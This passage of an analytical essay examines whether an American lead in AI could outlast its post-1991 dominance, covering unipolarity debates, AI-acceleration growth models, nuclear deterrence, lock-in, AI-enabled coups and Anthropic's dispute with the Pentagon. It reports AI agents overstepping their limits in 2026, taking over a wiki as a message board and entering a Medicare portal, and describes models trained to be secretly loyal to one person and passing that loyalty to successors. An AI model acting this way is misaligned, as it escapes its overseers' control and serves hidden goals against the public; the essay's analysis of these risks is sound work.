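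Waltz was probably right that NATO enlargement damaged relations with Russia and helped its hardliners, but enlargement is a poor explanation for the invasion of 2022. The worst decision may have been the compromise of April 2008, when NATO announced that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members but gave them no date and no protection. This gave Russia a new grievance and several years to act on it.

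The Iraq war drew the most open resistance from America's own allies. Robert Pape's article *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) argued that other countries had tolerated American power because they thought its intentions were harmless, and that a policy of preventive war was changing their minds. They could not stop the United States by force, so they tried to delay its policies and make them more expensive. France, Germany and Russia denied it United Nations approval, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. Pape warned that this soft balancing could turn into hard balancing if the United States kept acting alone.

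In the same issue of the journal, Brooks and Wohlforth answered that each of these events had a simpler explanation. Gerhard Schröder opposed the war while running for re-election in Germany, where it was deeply unpopular. Most Turks opposed it too. Russia sold arms to China and a reactor to Iran because its factories needed the money. If all of this counted as balancing, every disagreement with Washington would count as evidence for the theory.

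They seem to be right about the motives, and the allies' resistance never turned into hard balancing. France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009, and Germany went back to relying on American protection. But whatever its motives, the resistance was costly for the United States. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, whereas American taxpayers paid for nearly all of the Iraq War. Layne points out in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that countries may be trying to balance even though no new great power has appeared. Some may be "leash-slipping", or building enough strength to stop depending on the United States, without planning to confront it.

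Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* argues more broadly that unipolarity itself causes the trouble. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. That period accounts for over a quarter of the country's total time at war but less than a tenth of its history. Countries with nuclear weapons can deter the United States, but weaker countries that quarrel with it no longer have a rival superpower to protect them. They can give in or try to get nuclear weapons, which may provoke the attack they fear. Monteiro thinks this danger exists even if the United States only wants to preserve the status quo. If it withdraws from the world instead, other countries are more likely to fight each other.

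Wohlforth (2012) admired the argument but disagreed with its title, which calls unipolarity "not peaceful". He replied that the unipolar period was, by nearly any measure, the most peaceful since the modern system of states began, and that counting years in which a great power is at war is a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He thought unipolarity allowed the United States to fight those wars but did not make it do so, and that the country could learn to avoid more.

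Wohlforth is right about the world as a whole, at least up to 2012. But Monteiro's count is more relevant to why challengers arose, because a government in Tehran or Pyongyang cared about how often the United States had recently removed governments like its own, not how many people were dying in wars worldwide.

In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro is more hopeful about how long unipolarity can last. If a war with the leader would do terrible harm to both sides, a rising country that already has nuclear weapons is fairly safe and does not need to match the leader's army. It can concentrate on getting rich, as long as the leader does not try to hold back its economy. This describes China in the 1990s and 2000s quite well. But the theory also implies that an AI-powered 1991 could be less stable than the original. Amodei thinks powerful AI might overcome nuclear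 deterrence, and he wants to deny China the chips it needs to keep up. Those are the two conditions under which Monteiro expects a challenger to fight back.

Greater American restraint probably would not have delayed China's growth much, because that growth had little to do with Kosovo or Iraq. It might have slowed the military programmes and kept Russia and China further apart. But restraint would sometimes have meant failing to protect a democracy. In 1996 the United States was protecting the right of Taiwan, a new democracy, to hold an election, and this did as much as anything to convince China that it needed weapons against American carriers. A coalition committed to defending democracies will keep having to choose between protecting them and avoiding provocation.

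### Is it over?

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) accept that America's lead has narrowed and that China has created a "fiercely contested zone" near its shores. But they still call the world unipolar, because no other country can project military power across the globe and China remains well behind in the most advanced technologies. They say the world has moved from "total" to "partial" unipolarity since the 1990s.

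Shifrinson objects that great powers have never had to equal the strongest state. Austria-Hungary was a great power in 1914 despite its backwardness, and the Soviet Union never came close to matching American technology. He thinks a country qualifies if other leading states must take it into account in peacetime and it could put up a good fight in a war. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Ukraine would pass this test, and that by that standard the world has always been multipolar, even during the Cold War. Their criticism of his definition is fair, but it doesn't answer the Soviet example. China's economy is larger compared with America's than the Soviet economy ever was. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), Jennifer Lind measures China against the great powers of the past two centuries and concludes that the world has two superpowers again.

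In the same debate, the former American official Anne-Marie Slaughter counts the European Union as a third pole, since its economy is nearly as large as China's. Brooks and Wohlforth disagree. They argue that a pole must be able to use its resources at any time and for any purpose, and that the Union's members are too divided to do that. Amodei's coalition would fail the same test unless its members gave up much of their independence.

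Some people in Washington would rather adapt to a multipolar world than argue about whether it exists. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, a response to Brooks and Wohlforth, urges the United States to embrace multipolarity and push its allies to do more for their own defence. In January 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the unipolar world an anomaly produced by the end of the Cold War.

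Much of the dispute is about words, as Brooks and Wohlforth say of Shifrinson's criticism. Both sides agree that the United States is the strongest country and that it can do less than it could in the 1990s. Whether "1991" has lasted depends on what it means. The United States has had the most power for 35 years, but by the early 2010s it could no longer send ships to the Taiwan Strait without much fear of losing them.

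Brooks and Wohlforth argue that even the worst plausible outcome, in which Russia keeps a fifth of Ukraine and China takes Taiwan, would not really transform either country's position in the world. This may be true of Ukraine, but they overlook Taiwan's chip factories. If AI matters as much as Amodei thinks, depriving the democracies of those chips could change the balance of power more than anything China has done since 1991, even if China did not capture the factories in working order.

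## Could a lead in AI last longer than America's lead after 1991?

In 1991 the American economy was 16 times as large as China's, and that lead mostly disappeared within a generation. In AI the United States is only months ahead. Such a short lead could outlast the old one only if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, or if the leader quickly turns its lead into an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models.

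### How big is the lead?

Most estimates of America's lead over China in 2026 run from a few months to a year. Anthropic estimated at least several months in May, and its co-founder Jack Clark estimated six months to a year in October, according to 快科技's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other companies see a smaller gap. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model, and claimed that it performed about as well as the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The same month, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). Neither company is neutral, since Moonshot wants customers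 and Anthropic wants tighter export controls.

These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that American companies also keep stronger models for their own research. The real lead might therefore be somewhat longer.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers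 has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use American chips, some smuggled and some in foreign data centers.

### What a lead in months is worth

How much better the leader's AI is depends on how fast AI improves. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so that a company can get the same result with a sixth of the computing power. If both sides improve at this rate, a country that is m months behind trails by a factor of

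6^(m/12)

A follower whose algorithms were seven months behind the leader's would need about 2.8 times as much computing power to match it. If the gap were twenty-four months, the longest lead that Anthropic hopes to secure, the follower would need 36 times as much.

Parrack thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. At sixfold progress a year, that advantage equals about eight months of progress, which is roughly the whole lead. On these very rough numbers, American companies may be ahead only because they have more chips, not because they have better ideas, although some of the Chinese ideas probably came from American models.

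Whether the factor grows or shrinks over time depends on whether progress speeds up as AI gets better. Let C stand for capability, and suppose that

dC/dt = C^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by C gives the growth rate, C^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and capability grows exponentially. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as capability increases, and if b is negative, it falls.

Now suppose that China follows exactly the same path as the United States, with a lag of L. For any b other than zero, the ratio between their capabilities at time t is

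R = (1 + L/(T − t))^(1/b)

If b is positive, T is the future date at which the model reaches infinity, and the ratio grows without limit as that date approaches. If b is negative, T lies in the past and the ratio shrinks toward 1. The table shows what happens to a seven-month lag if the leader is currently improving sixfold a year.

| | Ratio now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
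| b = 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 16 |
| b = 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| b = −0.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

(The first column varies a little because the three cases imply different growth over the past seven months.)

With b at 0.2, the ratio becomes infinite after 2.8 years. An infinite ratio is impossible, so b would have to fall as AI ran into limits on chips, energy or what is physically possible. If both countries eventually reach the same ceiling, China gets there seven months after the United States and the ratio returns to 1. Even explosive AI progress would then give the leader an enormous advantage for only a few months.

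If b is zero, the lead lasts as long as neither side changes speed. But if China improved sevenfold a year and the United States sixfold, China would catch up in just under seven years. If China improved eightfold a year instead, it would catch up in less than four.

A leader can make a temporary lead last only by improving at least as fast as the follower forever, or by using the lead to get something that remains after the follower catches up.

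### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Two effects determine b. It rises because better AI can do more of the research, and falls because the remaining ideas get harder to find.

The best evidence on the balance comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

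The figure of two is quite uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. 吴's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (2026), adds that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though the team saw signs that this might be coming.

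A faster pace does not by itself show that b is positive, because Anthropic might have sped up once, when AI became good enough to be useful, and then stayed at the new speed. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even a constant faster pace would be hard to sustain. Capability depends on both algorithms and computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers'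 labour by about ten, while Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve.

METR's result gives a crude estimate of b. METR compared the year after October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the midpoints of the two periods are about 16 months apart. If capability grew sixfold a year at first and then 36-fold a year, which is twice the growth rate, it rose about 27-fold between the midpoints. Since the growth rate is C^b, b would be ln 2 / ln 27, or about 0.2. METR's lowest and highest figures for the speed-up give 0.04 and 0.26. All of these values are positive, but the calculation assumes that better AI caused all of the acceleration. Some of it came from other causes, especially in late 2025, and without that part b could be close to zero.

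If b really is 0.2, AI could improve very fast. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests the opposite. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the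 lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both companies could be right about themselves, which would fit METR's figure being lower when it includes other companies' models. Acceleration would then depend on how a company works as well as how capable its models are, so China might not speed up seven months after the United States does.

Better evidence may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

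### Would China stay on the same path?

The United States could also keep its lead by improving faster than China at every level of capability, which its chips might make possible. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the American side improved sixfold a year, the Chinese side would improve only about 2.6-fold, and the American lead would grow from 2.8-fold to about 15-fold in two years.

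Nothing like this seems to have happened so far. If American research had been nearly twice as fast for years, the lead should be much longer than a few months. Parrack could reply that extra chips speed up research more now that AI does much of the work. Anthropic says Chinese companies have made up the difference with smuggled chips and copying.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, by copying models, smuggling chips, spying or simply using American models in their research. A country that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the leader, but it won't fall very far behind either, because every new American model gives it something new to copy.

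Theft could end a lead in models even faster. Parrack warns that if China stole the weights of an American model, the numbers that store what it has learned, China could close much or all of the gap overnight. American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. But China would still have only a ninth of America's computing power, so it could run only about a ninth as many copies. The lead in chips is therefore much more secure than the lead in models.

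Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* that even the lead in chips is temporary. He doesn't think "anything more than a few years is possible", because China will eventually build its own chips. If he is right, there can be no permanent difference in growth, and the United States would have to turn its lead into some other advantage within those few years.

### Outgrowing everyone else

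Economic size is one thing that could make a lead in AI last. Tom Davidson of Forethought asked in a 2025 paper, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Workforce and technology normally limit how fast an economy can grow. If AI and robots did the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output and better technology. Growth might then accelerate as the economy got bigger. This would be a positive b for a whole economy, and a country that started slightly ahead could end up with nearly all of the world's output.

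Whether a lead of one or two years is enough depends on how fast the leader's economy grows. Amodei has suggested that AI might raise growth to 10 or 20 percent a year. The United States produces 26 percent of the world's output. If it grew by 20 percent a year for two years while all other countries grew by 3 percent, its share would rise to 32 percent, a big gain but not dominance. Reaching 90 percent at those rates would take about 21 years. If the American economy instead doubled every year, its share would reach 57 percent in two years.

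An economy that doubles every year needs factories that build more factories. China is the largest manufacturer, so once it has a good robot design, it might be better placed than the United States to build a million robots.

Outgrowing the world also conflicts with the rest of Amodei's plan. The entente strategy offers countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support, and Anthropic wants the United States to export its AI widely. Countries that get good AI will grow faster too. The coalition as a whole might still outgrow its rivals, but the more it shares AI's benefits, the less any one member will pull ahead.

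### Nuclear weapons

Military force could work faster than economic growth if nuclear weapons did not deter its use. Amodei is not sure that they would still deter a country with powerful AI. He adds that a government might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones, even one about to conquer its country. A rival might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that there was never a clear moment to retaliate.

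Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more confident in deterrence. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they argue that to avoid nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched. AI could help with all three, but physical obstacles would remain and defenders could hide their weapons better or build more, so no leader could be sure that such an attack would work.

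Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose China has 600 warheads and the United States has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average six would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 400. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead, that chance would be only about 55 percent.

This calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the whole command system could disable all of them at once, so it is probably the most serious threat to deterrence. But an American president would have to risk several cities on an attack that nobody could fully test in advance. The United States risked much less during its four-year nuclear monopoly, and it still did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

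Nuclear weapons help a government survive more than they help it achieve its other goals. Even against a nuclear-armed China, an American lead in AI could, for example, decide a conventional war over Taiwan or deter China from starting one. This would be a real upper hand, but China's government would survive and have strong reasons to catch up.

China might also act before it had fallen too far behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China.

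### Could AI make an arrangement permanent?

The most literal case for "eternal" is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep a set of values or rules in force for millions of years.

Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or misread what the founders wanted, but AI systems need not die. An institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places, use error correction to repair damaged copies, and consult AI systems that understand the description whenever a dispute arises. Other AI systems could carry out the decisions and check one another for changes. The institution would still need to defend itself against outsiders, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could do if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it enough power.

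All of this requires AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it. It also requires that a country already have either the power to impose its terms or its rivals' agreement to them. A country with a two-year lead could not lock in its position against a nuclear-armed rival that refused to cooperate, but it might lock in a deal that the rival had accepted.

The political route in Amodei's plan has lacked a way to hold both the coalition and China to their promises. An AI system that both sides had inspected might provide one, by enforcing a treaty in a way that neither could later undo. The Soviet Union distrusted the American offer of 1946 partly because the United States could take what it wanted and then back out. China might accept lasting limits more readily if the system also kept the coalition from abandoning its promises. But building it would take a great deal of trust, and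 the treaty would resemble a shared constitution much more than an American victory.

Lock-in methods would also work for a dictatorship, and a democracy that locked in today's policies would give up the ability to correct them.

### Inventing and using

Any of these conversions has to happen before the rival catches up, and several writers think most uses of AI will take too long.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely a country uses a new technology matters more than who invents it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through many industries, and became the largest economic power. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some chips, but the United States made better use of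 computers across its economy. These changes took decades. If AI spreads at a similar speed, China will have equally good models long before the United States has made full use of its own.

Ding's theory does not necessarily favour China, since he has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than its research strength would suggest. But China's leaders seem to be betting on this kind of competition. According to JPMorganChase, America is betting that the best models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more.

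Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in models becomes military domination. An AI-driven drone needs minerals, components, factories, energy, trained soldiers and a way to reach the battlefield, and a better model supplies none of these directly. One country could have the best model for mathematics while another used AI in more of its factories. He wants anyone who warns about a lead to say which ability they mean, how large the difference is, and whether the other side can counter it.

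Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Commanding an army and running a foreign policy are both highly open-ended.

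Anthropic disagrees about military uses. It argues that when a new model becomes good at finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drones, a government can use these abilities "in weeks, not years". In its best example, which is defensive, the makers of the Firefox browser used early access to the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Anthropic is probably right about software, and Ding is probably right about most other areas. A one-year lead could be very valuable in cyber operations, which require no manufacturing, but do little for an army or an economy. Cyber advantages also tend to fade, because defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers use. To turn such a lead into a lasting advantage, a country would have to use it aggressively and soon.

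### Would the winner control its AI?

All of these ways of turning a lead in AI into a lasting advantage depend on the AI doing what its owner wants. Tegmark expects the winner of the race to lose control of its AI, so he considers the entente strategy fundamentally flawed, whatever one thinks about China or democracy.

He concludes that countries should restrain their own companies out of self-interest. A race normally continues because each side fears the other will get the prize. If both governments believe there is no prize, each has a reason to stop even if it doesn't trust the other, and they can still compete to build AI tools that people can control. The argument depends on both governments believing this, because one that thinks it has a good chance of controlling superintelligence may keep going. The other would then have to worry about what happens if that attempt succeeds and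 what happens if it fails.

Events in 2026 have made Tegmark's worry more concrete. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Parrack lists cases in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. These systems were far from superintelligent and people regained control, but the company that lost control was one of the leaders in AI. Clark thinks Chinese companies have avoided such swarms only because their models are too stupid, and that they will face the same problem within months.

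Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself about this danger. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI might escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats AI as a weapon that does what its owner wants. The two views can be consistent if careful developers keep control and careless ones don't, which is roughly what Amodei believes. But the growth model makes his position harder to defend. A lead widens by itself only if b is positive, and then each generation of AI arrives faster than the last, leaving less time to check whether it is safe. So the United States is most likely to lose control of its AI under the conditions that would help its lead most.

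Amodei's proposals to slow AI development are a partial answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws that prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One proposal is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

The gain in time would be modest. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, research continues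 with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the model of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he wants an agreement with China.

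A slowdown that gained more time would put more of the lead at risk. If the United States cut its progress from sixfold to threefold a year and China continued at sixfold, a seven-month lead would disappear in about 18 months. Parrack is more optimistic because of America's advantage in chips. American companies could use twice as much computing power for research as China does and still have plenty left for safety, security and ordinary use. They might not lose much time, since safety work could prevent accidents like those that have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

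China would probably slow down as well, to the extent that it relies on copying American models. Nobody knows how much it does, but tilmanr and Schaeffer think this matters more than how many months China is behind today.

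## Would the winning coalition stay democratic, and would outsiders accept it?

If the democracies gained a lead in AI and kept control of their systems, a few people in their governments and companies would have better tools for fighting, spying and persuading than anyone has ever had. Amodei's plan depends on those people giving up power when voters tell them to. It also needs countries that often quarrel to work together, and billions of people outside the coalition to accept its lead.

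### Soldiers can refuse

The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers deliberately acted slowly, and within about three hours enough lawmakers had entered the building to reject the decree by 190 votes to 0.

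In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers to hold buildings and officials to carry out decrees, all of whom can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a president, a general or the head of an AI company may no longer need them.

The simplest danger is AI that obeys whoever is in charge. A government that replaces soldiers and officials with it gives its leader a workforce that won't refuse orders. Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to a particular person and to behave normally until the day it was supposed to help them. If that model then worked on its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a small group might keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a coup and break into its opponents' computers while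 everyone else had weaker ones.

A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the armed forces stayed in their barracks.

Armies buy new equipment slowly, so this probably won't be a danger next year, but rules are much easier to set before the weapons arrive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and more than one institution to have access to the strongest models.

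The entente strategy makes the last of these harder. A government racing a rival has good reasons to keep its best AI secret and let few people use it. The executive branch could then have a long lead in AI over Congress, the courts and the opposition, as well as over China.

### Citizens whom the state doesn't need

Democracy could also weaken without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people largely because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments in line. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the dependence would fade.

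Their main example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or some other income that its citizens do not produce. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison and describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose rulers have used oil money to keep their citizens fairly comfortable. These two countries are a better warning for rich democracies than Venezuela is, because they show that people can live well and still have little say in how they are governed.

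Norway is the obvious counterexample. It has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it was a solid democracy before it found the oil. Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich countries are afraid to cut their pensions.

So established democracies can probably survive for a long time without needing everyone's labour. But pensioners have power only because elections are hard to cancel, partly because a leader would need officials and soldiers to help cancel them. If AI made citizens less useful and replaced those officials and soldiers, a leader would have less reason to keep elections and an easier way to end them.

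### An immune system that could turn on the body

Amodei shares this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system. The world needs them to fight autocracies, but they might turn on the people they are supposed to protect. He argues that AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the usual safeguards, which some democracies are already letting erode.

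His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their enemies. He would forbid mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own people. He points out that the American government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could use them to infer most citizens' loyalties.

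He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turned some of this into proposals for legislation:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons themselves to recognise legitimate authority.
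- Neither the armed forces nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
- The government could no longer get around privacy law by buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

He wants checks on AI companies too, and compares the danger they pose to that of the East India Company, which came to govern much of India. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

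This sensible list addresses Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument fairly directly. But it omits propaganda, one of the two things Amodei wanted to forbid in January, and all of it relies on a government accepting limits on itself. For example, a judge could not rely on an off switch if the president could order engineers to disconnect it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By June, Anthropic had already found out how one democratic government reacted to limits of this kind.

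American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

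On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage the armed forces, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. He noted that one threat was based on Claude being a danger to national security and the other on it being essential. He thought mass surveillance of Americans was wrong, and legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them.

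The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin did not believe the government really feared sabotage. Just after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here".

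An appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the military considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court may well agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

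The dispute has not ended. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic has kept its two restrictions. But those restrictions don't protect anyone if the Pentagon uses another company's model, and Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

Anthropic was not obviously on the more democratic side. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Amodei, unlike the president, was not chosen by voters, and he agrees that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions. A country whose AI companies could each veto parts of its defence policy would have a different problem with unaccountable power.

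Congress could remove much of the disagreement by clearly prohibiting AI-powered mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could then accept "all lawful uses" without giving up that restriction. Legislation might do less to settle the disagreement over autonomous weapons, since it can't make the models more reliable.

The courts' record is mixed. Lin restrained the president and the defence secretary, as judges in a democracy should be able to. The appeals court was more deferential from the start. When it refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision, it was reluctant to manage how the military got vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then at war with Iran. But a contest with China over AI could last for decades, and governments could give judges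 a similar reason throughout.

The case also exposed a conflict between two kinds of safety. The Pentagon said it feared that a developer could quietly build its own wishes into a military model, which is close to the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Lin found no real reason to suspect Anthropic of this, but a government can reasonably check for it. However, the best protection against a coup is AI that refuses illegal orders, even when they come from the government, and such AI looks unreliable to a defence secretary. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas raised a similar worry at the hearing in May, that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

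### Who would belong to the coalition?

Amodei wants the coalition to start with "ideologically aligned democracies". He does not say who would judge whether a country qualifies, or what would happen if a member stopped qualifying.

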